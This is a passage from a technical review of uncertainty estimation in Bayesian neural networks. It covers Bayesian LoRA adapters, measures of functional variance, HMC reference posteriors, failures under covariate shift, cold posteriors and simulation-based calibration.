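The mean-field method's uncertainty could not distinguish the two cities at all, while the low-rank method's could. Both experiments suggest that correlations between weights have little effect on predictions near the training data but a large effect on uncertainty elsewhere. The ensemble detected Guangzhou best, but fewer than a third of the true values fell inside its intervals, so a method can rank OOD data well without producing useful intervals.

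### Bayesian adapters for language models

Fine-tuning a language model on a small dataset often makes it overconfident. In 2023, Seligmann and colleagues compared Bayesian methods for fine-tuning language models. Variational inference over the last layer was the most accurate by a large margin, but SWAG was the best calibrated. Deep ensembles, usually the strongest baseline, did badly. One plausible reason is that their members all start from the same pretrained weights and so end up similar.

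Recent work applies Bayesian inference only to a small add-on called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). LoRA keeps a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains a correction $BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and $r = 8$, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, learn a distribution over both $A$ and $B$. On models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, they report cuts of up to 84% in ECE and up to 76% in NLL, with competitive accuracy. An NLL cut that large suggests that the baseline was very overconfident. Suppose a model answers 80% of two-option questions correctly and always has a confidence of 0.8, which gives an NLL of 0.50. If a 76% cut ended there, the NLL must have started at about 2.1. Nearly all of that would come from the wrong answers, with the true answer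 getting a probability of about 0.00003 each time. Temperature scaling would also greatly improve a model that overconfident, so the most useful baseline is a temperature-scaled adapter.

Lin and colleagues also train with label smoothing, which moves 10% of the target probability from the correct answer to a uniform distribution over all answers. This discourages extreme confidence even without a posterior, so a fair baseline is an ordinary adapter trained with the same smoothing.

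*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) keeps $A$ and $B$ fixed after training and randomly switches the $r$ components on and off. Each component $j$ is on with learned probability $s_j$, and the method averages predictions over ten random settings. The paper treats a multiple-choice question as classification over the possible answers, so ECE works as it does for images.

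Their formula for the layer's output makes its variance easy to derive. With $h$ for the layer's input, $a_j$ for row $j$ of $A$ and $b_j$ for column $j$ of $B$, the variance of the output under the independent switches is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{r} s_j(1-s_j)\,(a_j h)^2\, b_j b_j^{\top}$$

The variance is zero if every $a_j h$ is zero, meaning that the adapter does not react to the input. A prompt unrelated to the fine-tuning task could therefore produce less variance than a familiar one, which is the opposite of what people want from a BNN. Whether this happens depends on what the adapter has learned. Low ECE and NLL on the fine-tuned task cannot rule it out, because they are measured only on prompts that the adapter was trained to handle. Measuring how well mutual information separates task prompts from unrelated prompts, using AUROC, would test for this directly.

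## Measuring functional variance directly and against a reference posterior

All four scores use only the averaged class probabilities, and averaging hides how much the sampled networks differ. A paper that makes a claim about the posterior should therefore also measure how much the sampled networks' predictions differ and, where possible, take the same measurements on a reference posterior.

### Measurements on the sampled networks

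**Logit variance** estimates functional variance directly. With many classes it needs one correction, because softmax ignores any number added to all the logits. Subtracting each network's mean logit over the classes removes this irrelevant part. With $\tilde f_k^{(s)}(x)$ for the corrected logit of class $k$ in sampled network $s$, and $\bar f_k(x)$ for its mean over the $S$ networks, the estimate for one input is

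$$\hat V(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{S-1}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \left(\tilde f_k^{(s)}(x) - \bar f_k(x)\right)^2$$

On average, dividing by $S-1$ gives the correct variance even with few samples, while dividing by $S$ gives a value that is too low. With two classes, the variance of the difference between the two logits is enough.

Mutual information (the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the sampled networks) cannot exceed $\ln S$ for $S$ sampled networks, so an ensemble of five can reach at most 1.61, even with 100 classes. Estimates from few samples are also too low on average, so comparisons need the same number of samples for each method.

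**Disagreement** is the share of pairs of sampled networks that predict different classes. It is easy to explain, but it misses differences in the predicted probabilities that leave the top class unchanged.

Suppose three BNNs, P, Q and R, each average two equally probable networks, and all of them see the same photograph:

| | Probability of "cat" in the two networks | Averaged probability | Logit variance | Mutual information | Do the predicted classes differ? |
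|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Q | 0.60, 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.02 | No |
| R | 0.42, 0.98 | 0.70 | 4.4 | 0.22 | Yes |

If the photograph shows a cat, it adds −ln 0.70, or 0.36, to each BNN's NLL. If their averaged probabilities also match on every other test input, the three BNNs have the same mean confidence, NLL and ECE, and the same AUROC when confidence is the score. An easy way to produce such a match is to train a single network to reproduce R's averaged predictions. To the extent that this succeeds, the network has R's four scores but no functional variance.

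Logit variance can also be large while mutual information is close to zero, for example when two networks have cat logits of 10 and 20 and both are almost certain of "cat". Logit variance measures the spread of the functions, while mutual information measures how much that spread affects the predicted probabilities. Logit variance is therefore the quantity to use for testing whether the functions spread out at inputs far from the data.

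### Variance against distance from the data

An average over a test set does not show where the variance is high. For a problem with one or two input dimensions, one can plot the variance over a grid that covers the training data, the gaps between clusters and the region beyond the data. It helps to check the gaps separately, because variance can be low between two clusters even when it grows beyond the data.

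A small example shows this with two models whose posteriors have exact formulas. The training data are ten points at $x = -2$ and ten at $x = 2$, with noise variance 1. One model is a straight line whose intercept and slope each have a standard normal prior. The other is a Gaussian process with the RBF kernel $k(x, x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, so the function values at two inputs are highly correlated only if the inputs are close.

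| Input | Variance, straight line | Variance, Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 2$, on a cluster | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| $x = 0$, in the gap | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| $x = 6$, beyond the data | 0.49 | 1.00 |

Both columns come from exact Bayesian inference. The straight line has its lowest variance in the middle of the gap, because data on both sides constrain its height there. The Gaussian process's variance in the gap is almost as high as its prior variance. A plot of variance against distance from the nearest training point would rise steadily for the Gaussian process but fall and then rise for the line.

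Uncertainty can't be mapped on a grid over the whole pixel space of images, but it can be mapped on a two-dimensional slice. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, by D'Angelo and Henning, plots the posterior standard deviation on the plane through a test image and the two training images closest to it. For an infinitely wide ReLU network trained on two digits, the points of lowest uncertainty on these planes barely looked like digits, and one ordinary test digit had a much higher uncertainty than an image of clothing.

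### Exact inference and the prior over functions

D'Angelo and Henning used such plots to question whether the true posterior of a neural network is good at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. A thought experiment shows that it need not be. Suppose a model contains only two functions, which differ at every input. Training data from one of them rule out the other, so no uncertainty remains, even at inputs far from the data.

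Real networks contain far more functions, so D'Angelo and Henning looked for a case with an exact answer. As its layers become infinitely wide, a BNN with suitably scaled Gaussian priors becomes a Gaussian process whose kernel follows from the architecture. In regression with Gaussian noise, its posterior variance then has an exact formula:

$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i(x_*)\, k(x_*, x_i)$$

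The first term is the variance before any data, and the sum is the reduction from the $n$ training points, with weights $\beta_i$ that depend on the data and the input. With an RBF kernel, the first term is constant and the sum is large only near training points, so the variance behaves roughly like a constant minus the density of the data. With the kernel of a ReLU network, however, the first term depends on the size of the input, and the kernel's value for two inputs is not a function of the distance between them.

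D'Angelo and Henning tested this on two-dimensional data. One dataset had two clusters, and another had two concentric rings, so the centre and the space between the rings were out of distribution. The infinitely wide ReLU network did not have high uncertainty in those empty regions. On the two clusters, a network with cosine activations behaved much like the RBF kernel. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on networks with finite layers gave similar results, so the behaviour is not an artefact of infinite width.

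The results on images are less damaging to ReLU networks. D'Angelo and Henning trained exact Gaussian processes on pairs of MNIST digits and used the remaining digits and FashionMNIST as OOD data:

| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, length scale 1 | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, length scale 5 | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| ReLU, one layer | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
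| Cosine, large weight variance | 99.0% | 0.895 | 0.973 |

The RBF kernel that looked ideal in two dimensions had no advantage here, probably because distance between pixel values is a poor measure of image similarity. The ReLU kernel did best on FashionMNIST. The two-dimensional plots of clusters and rings therefore don't predict which prior detects unfamiliar images well. The prior still matters, as those plots suggest. AUROC on FashionMNIST varies by ten points across the rows, although every row uses exact inference.

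A prior can also improve predictions while reducing uncertainty away from the data. D'Angelo and Henning fitted a noisy sine wave with an RBF kernel and with a kernel that allows only periodic functions. The periodic kernel had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029) and a higher marginal likelihood, but its uncertainty did not grow outside the training range. This is correct behaviour for a periodic function, so a test that rewards uncertainty on every distant input would rank the less accurate RBF model higher.

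They conclude that OOD performance cannot be used to judge an approximation unless the true posterior's performance on the same problem is known. For example, if a network's true posterior has an AUROC of 0.88, an approximation with an AUROC of 0.95 detects OOD data better than the true posterior does, but may approximate it poorly.

### Small and large comparisons with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

In the small regression problem on which Uppal and colleagues compared methods with HMC, Adversarial Variational Bayes (a method that trains an extra network to compare two distributions) had far too little functional variance in the regions without data, as did the mean-field method. Their new method came much closer to HMC. Both Adversarial Variational Bayes and the new method used the same network to generate weights, so the improvement probably comes from the new training objective.

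This is the most direct evidence in Uppal and colleagues' paper that the method approximates the posterior, but they judged the match by eye. The average ratio of the two standard deviations over the gap would have quantified it. On five regression datasets, with networks of 501 to 751 weights, they compared test scores instead. The method's log-likelihood was within 0.12 of HMC's on four datasets, but on the fifth, Naval, it was 6.74 and HMC's was 7.79. They had no reference posterior for the image classifiers.

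Izmailov and colleagues produced a reference posterior for a much larger network, a 20-layer ResNet trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. They left out data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) because it has no clean interpretation as a likelihood. They also replaced batch normalisation, which makes the training images depend on one another. They ran three HMC chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and every step needed the gradient over the full training set. The whole run took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

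They then compared cheaper methods with the averaged HMC predictions $\hat p$ in two ways. Agreement is the share of test inputs on which both predict the same class:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_j \hat p(j \mid x_i) = \arg\max_j p(j \mid x_i)\right]$$

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, averaged over the inputs:

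$$\text{total variation} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left|\,p(k \mid x_i) - \hat p(k \mid x_i)\,\right|$$

If HMC gives "cat" a probability of 0.55 and another method gives 0.45, the total variation is only 0.10, but the methods disagree about the class. The table gives results on ordinary test images and on corrupted ones, averaged over all corruptions and intensities. SGLD and cyclical SGHMC are samplers that use small batches instead of the full training set.

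| Method | Accuracy, clean | Agreement, clean | Total variation, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Single ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% | 0.334 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% | 0.245 |
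| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% | 0.194 |

The first row is a realistic ceiling, since we can't expect a method to match HMC better than HMC matches itself. Cyclical SGHMC's agreement is within about a point of that ceiling on clean images but five points below it on corrupted images. HMC also matches itself less well on corrupted images, so the reference is less reliable on the kind of data where the claims about functional variance apply.

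Agreement and total variation compare averaged predictions, so they can't detect a difference between P, Q and R. A method could get the highest achievable score on both and still have the wrong functional variance. The missing step is to compute the logit variance of both the method and the reference on the same inputs. The ratio of the two variances shows whether the method has too much or too little variance, and their rank correlation shows whether the method's variance tends to be higher on the same inputs as the reference's.

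Izmailov and colleagues also used HMC, which gives the best available estimate of the true posterior, to detect OOD inputs, with confidence as the score. Its AUROC was 0.857 on CIFAR-100 and 0.881 on SVHN, slightly better than the deep ensemble's 0.853 on both. Mahalanobis, a specialised OOD detector based on distances in the network's feature space, did better on CIFAR-100 (0.882) and much better on SVHN (0.991).

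### How far to trust the reference

No test can confirm that an HMC run was long enough to reach the true posterior. Izmailov and colleagues used the standard diagnostic, $\hat R$, which divides the variance of the pooled samples by the average variance within each chain. A value near 1 means that each chain covers about the same range as all the chains together. If two chains each have a variance of 1 around means of 0 and 2, the pooled variance is 2, so $\hat R$ is 2 and the chains have explored different regions.

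About 91% of the predicted probabilities on the CIFAR-10 test set had an $\hat R$ below 1.1. Some weights had very large values, so the chains did not sample the same distribution over weights. Predictions matter more than weights for a BNN, but the check covered only ordinary test images, and chains that agree there could still differ on OOD images. $\hat R$ also can't detect a region that every chain missed.

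### When the true posterior predicts badly

HMC was 70.9% accurate on corrupted images, lower than every approximate method in the table and slightly lower than a single ordinary network. Of the four small-batch samplers Izmailov and colleagues tested, the two with the highest agreement with HMC on corrupted images had the lowest accuracy there.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced this to weights that the training data leave undetermined. In MNIST, the corner pixels are zero in every training image, so the first-layer weights attached to them never affect a training prediction, and their posterior is the same as their prior. Each posterior sample contains random values for these weights, but they are zero in the MAP network because weight decay removes any weight that does not help to fit the data.

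The difference is harmless until a corruption makes the corners grey. Suppose 100 corner pixels take the value 0.5 and the prior variance of each weight is 0.1. Each first-layer neuron in a sampled network then receives an additional random input with variance 100 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 2.5, while neurons in the MAP network receive none.

The same happens with any linear dependence between inputs. If two neighbouring pixels are equal in all training images, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. When noise makes the two pixels unequal, the network's output depends on this random difference. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proved this for fully connected layers and extended the proof to convolutional layers, where the dependence must hold within small image patches.

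Their experiments support the explanation. They added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. This barely affected the MAP network but lowered the BNN's accuracy. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the images vary most. Rotating, shifting or scaling the digits, which mostly preserves the linear dependencies, had little effect on the BNN's accuracy. Under fog and brightness changes, a BNN with a heavier-tailed prior was no better than random guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet sampled with HMC had an accuracy of 44%, against 69% for the MAP network, although HMC was more than five percentage points more accurate on clean images.

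Here the true posterior behaves as people want a BNN to, because its sampled functions disagree more on inputs outside the training distribution. But the added randomness also makes the averaged prediction less accurate. This loss does not occur in a model that is linear in its weights, where the average prediction equals the MAP prediction. A deep ensemble avoids the problem because it averages several networks that all have weights near zero in the directions the training data do not determine. SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout also stay close to ordinary training. These methods perform better under distribution shift because they depart from the posterior.

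As a remedy, the researchers proposed the EmpCov prior, which gives the first-layer weights a small variance in directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. It made the BNNs consistently more robust on CIFAR-10, where they became competitive with deep ensembles, especially on images from another dataset. It did not remove the problem entirely, as the BNN still did worse than the MAP network on images with altered contrast.

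A closer approximation to the posterior can therefore score worse on shifted data than a poorer one, as Deshpande and colleagues found for NLL in linear models. A method that outperforms HMC on corrupted images may be more useful in practice, but the result is evidence against the claim that it approximates the posterior well.

### Cold posteriors and the case for usefulness

Many researchers would reply that nobody deploys a posterior for its own sake. If an approximation is more accurate and better calibrated than the exact answer, a user should prefer the approximation. The longest dispute about this concerns cold posteriors, which sharpen the posterior with a temperature $T$ below 1:

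$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \bigl(p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\bigr)^{1/T}$$

This temperature changes the distribution over weights, unlike the one in temperature scaling. If the posterior is Gaussian, sharpening multiplies its covariance by $T$. In a linearised network the functional variance shrinks by the same factor, so a variance of 20 becomes 0.2 at $T = 0.01$, and a very cold posterior gives nearly the same predictions as the MAP network.

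In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that BNNs predicted worse than ordinary networks at $T = 1$ and needed a cold posterior to do well. Some took this to mean that the usual Gaussian prior is wrong. Izmailov and colleagues disagreed. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, their HMC samples had the best accuracy and log-likelihood at $T = 1$ of all the temperatures they tried. Only ECE improved at lower temperatures, and the improvement was slight. When they reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without data augmentation, the advantage of cold posteriors disappeared.

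Augmentation could produce the effect because the network trains on many versions of each image while the likelihood counts each image once. A temperature of 0.2 raises the likelihood to the fifth power, as if every label had been observed five times, which may compensate for the undercount. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, summarise later research and similarly attribute much of the effect to data augmentation and the choice of likelihood for classification. They see no need to conclude that the Bayesian posterior is the wrong target.

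Under covariate shift, the benefit of sharpening is less clear than the large HMC study suggested. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested $T = 0.01$ on smaller networks and found that results improved for some kinds of noise but worsened on MNIST images with changed brightness or added stripes. Averaged over all corruptions, the gain was small.

Sommer and Rügamer accept that nobody can guarantee convergence for a large BNN, so sampling is an approximation too, and they aim for a better and more trustworthy approximation rather than a perfect one. This is a reasonable research goal, but a paper still has to state its claim. If the claim is better predictions, the four scores and good baselines are the right evidence. If the claim is a better posterior, the reference posterior must use the same prior and temperature $T$ as the method, because a cold posterior is a different target.

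### Models with exact answers

In models with a closed-form posterior, one can check a method without sampling. The usual choices are linear regression with Gaussian noise and regression with an infinitely wide network. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) took its reference posteriors from long sampling runs, checked them with $\hat R$ and effective sample size, and then tested the same sampler on 30 tasks with exact posteriors. The relative error of the sampler's covariance was 0.0026, against 0.073 for the new method, so errors in the reference were too small to affect the comparison.

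Models with exact posteriors also help to decide whether to compare weights or predictions. *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear model whose output is the average of its weights plus noise. With two weights, each with a prior variance of 2, the average and half the difference both have a prior variance of 1. The data depend only on the average, so if they reduce its variance to 0.1, half the difference still has a variance of 1. A mean-field Gaussian with the correct means and a variance of 0.2 for each weight gives the average the correct variance of 0.1, so it makes the same predictions as the exact posterior. But it also gives half the difference a variance of 0.1, and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior is 0.70.

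Two weight distributions can therefore be far apart even when their predictions are identical. Kurle and colleagues show that this distance still affects training, because variational inference minimises this divergence, and the penalty moves the mean-field solution away from the one with the right predictions. As the number of weights grows, the solution reverts to the prior regardless of the data.

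### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration needs neither an exact posterior nor a reference sampler, because it generates data for which the true weights are known:

1. Draw a weight setting $w^*$ from the prior.
2. Simulate training labels from the network with weights $w^*$.
3. Run the approximate method on these labels and draw, for example, 99 networks from its posterior.
4. Choose a quantity to check, such as the logit at a fixed input, and count how many of the 99 networks give a lower value than $w^*$.
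5. Repeat all of this several hundred times.

If the method samples from the true posterior, $w^*$ is statistically indistinguishable from the 99 draws, so every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely. Too little functional variance puts $w^*$ outside the range of the samples too often, so the counts pile up at 0 and 99, while too much makes them pile up in the middle. Using an OOD input in step 4 tests the functional variance on the kind of data that papers make claims about.

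A method that ignores the data and returns the prior passes the test for any such logit, because $w^*$ also came from the prior. The test would therefore not detect the collapse that Kurle and colleagues describe. Checking the likelihood of the simulated labels would reveal it, since the weights that produced the labels usually fit them much better than random draws from the prior do.

The procedure also requires hundreds of training runs, which limits it to small networks or approximations that take little compute. It averages over datasets labelled by networks with random weights, and these datasets may look nothing like real ones, so a method could pass and still approximate the posterior badly on CIFAR-10.

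### Sampling as a reference in 2025 and 2026

In 2021, computing a reference posterior for one medium-sized network took hundreds of specialised chips, but sampling now takes far less compute. Sommer and Rügamer report that, from a good starting point, sampling a chain takes about as long as the training that produced that point, whereas earlier methods took 10 to 100 times as long. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026), sampling added 25% to the compute for training a deep ensemble.

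The new samplers also predict well. Sommer and Rügamer collected results from several papers:

| Network | Weights sampled | Measure | Optimised baseline | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Test log-likelihood | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Test log-likelihood | −0.99 | −0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | NLL | 0.56 | 0.31 |
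| Llama 3 language model, fine-tuned | 218 million of 8 billion | AUROC for OOD detection | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The baselines are deep ensembles in the first two rows, an average of weights from one training run in the third, and ordinary training in the fourth. These comparisons use predictive scores, so they show that sampling is useful but not how close the samples are to the posterior. The language model had a slightly worse loss on English text after sampling, 4.40 compared with 4.20.

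*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes HMC as a principled reference for approximations that need less computation, if the run has enough samples and a well-tuned step size. Faster samplers relax these conditions, and most omit the accept-or-reject step that corrects the error from taking finite steps. Sommer and Rügamer argue that this error is usually smaller than the errors from a poor starting point and from too few samples, because the correction makes a sampler reject most of its moves in high dimensions.

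Each chain also tends to stay near the network it started from. *From Global to Local* (2025) therefore proposes judging samplers by how well they describe the posterior around one solution, and tests five algorithms this way on models with up to about 100 million weights. Such a local reference suits a Laplace approximation, which describes only the area around the MAP network. A method meant to cover many separate solutions has to be tested against many chains with different starting points.

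Standard convergence diagnostics are of limited use. Sommer and Rügamer call $\hat R$ on weights uninformative for BNNs, since many weight settings represent the same function, and warn that diagnostics on predictions can give better scores to chains that are too similar. A practical alternative is to split the chains into two halves and compute the logit variance on the OOD inputs with each half. The difference between the two estimates shows how precise the reference is, and a method that differs from the reference by less than this cannot be distinguished from it.

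Sommer and Rügamer recommend that researchers save most or all of their posterior samples instead of discarding the majority, and propose shared collections of these samples as benchmarks. With such a collection, developers of a new approximation could compare its logit variance with that of the reference posterior on any OOD dataset by running the stored networks on the images, without running a sampler themselves.
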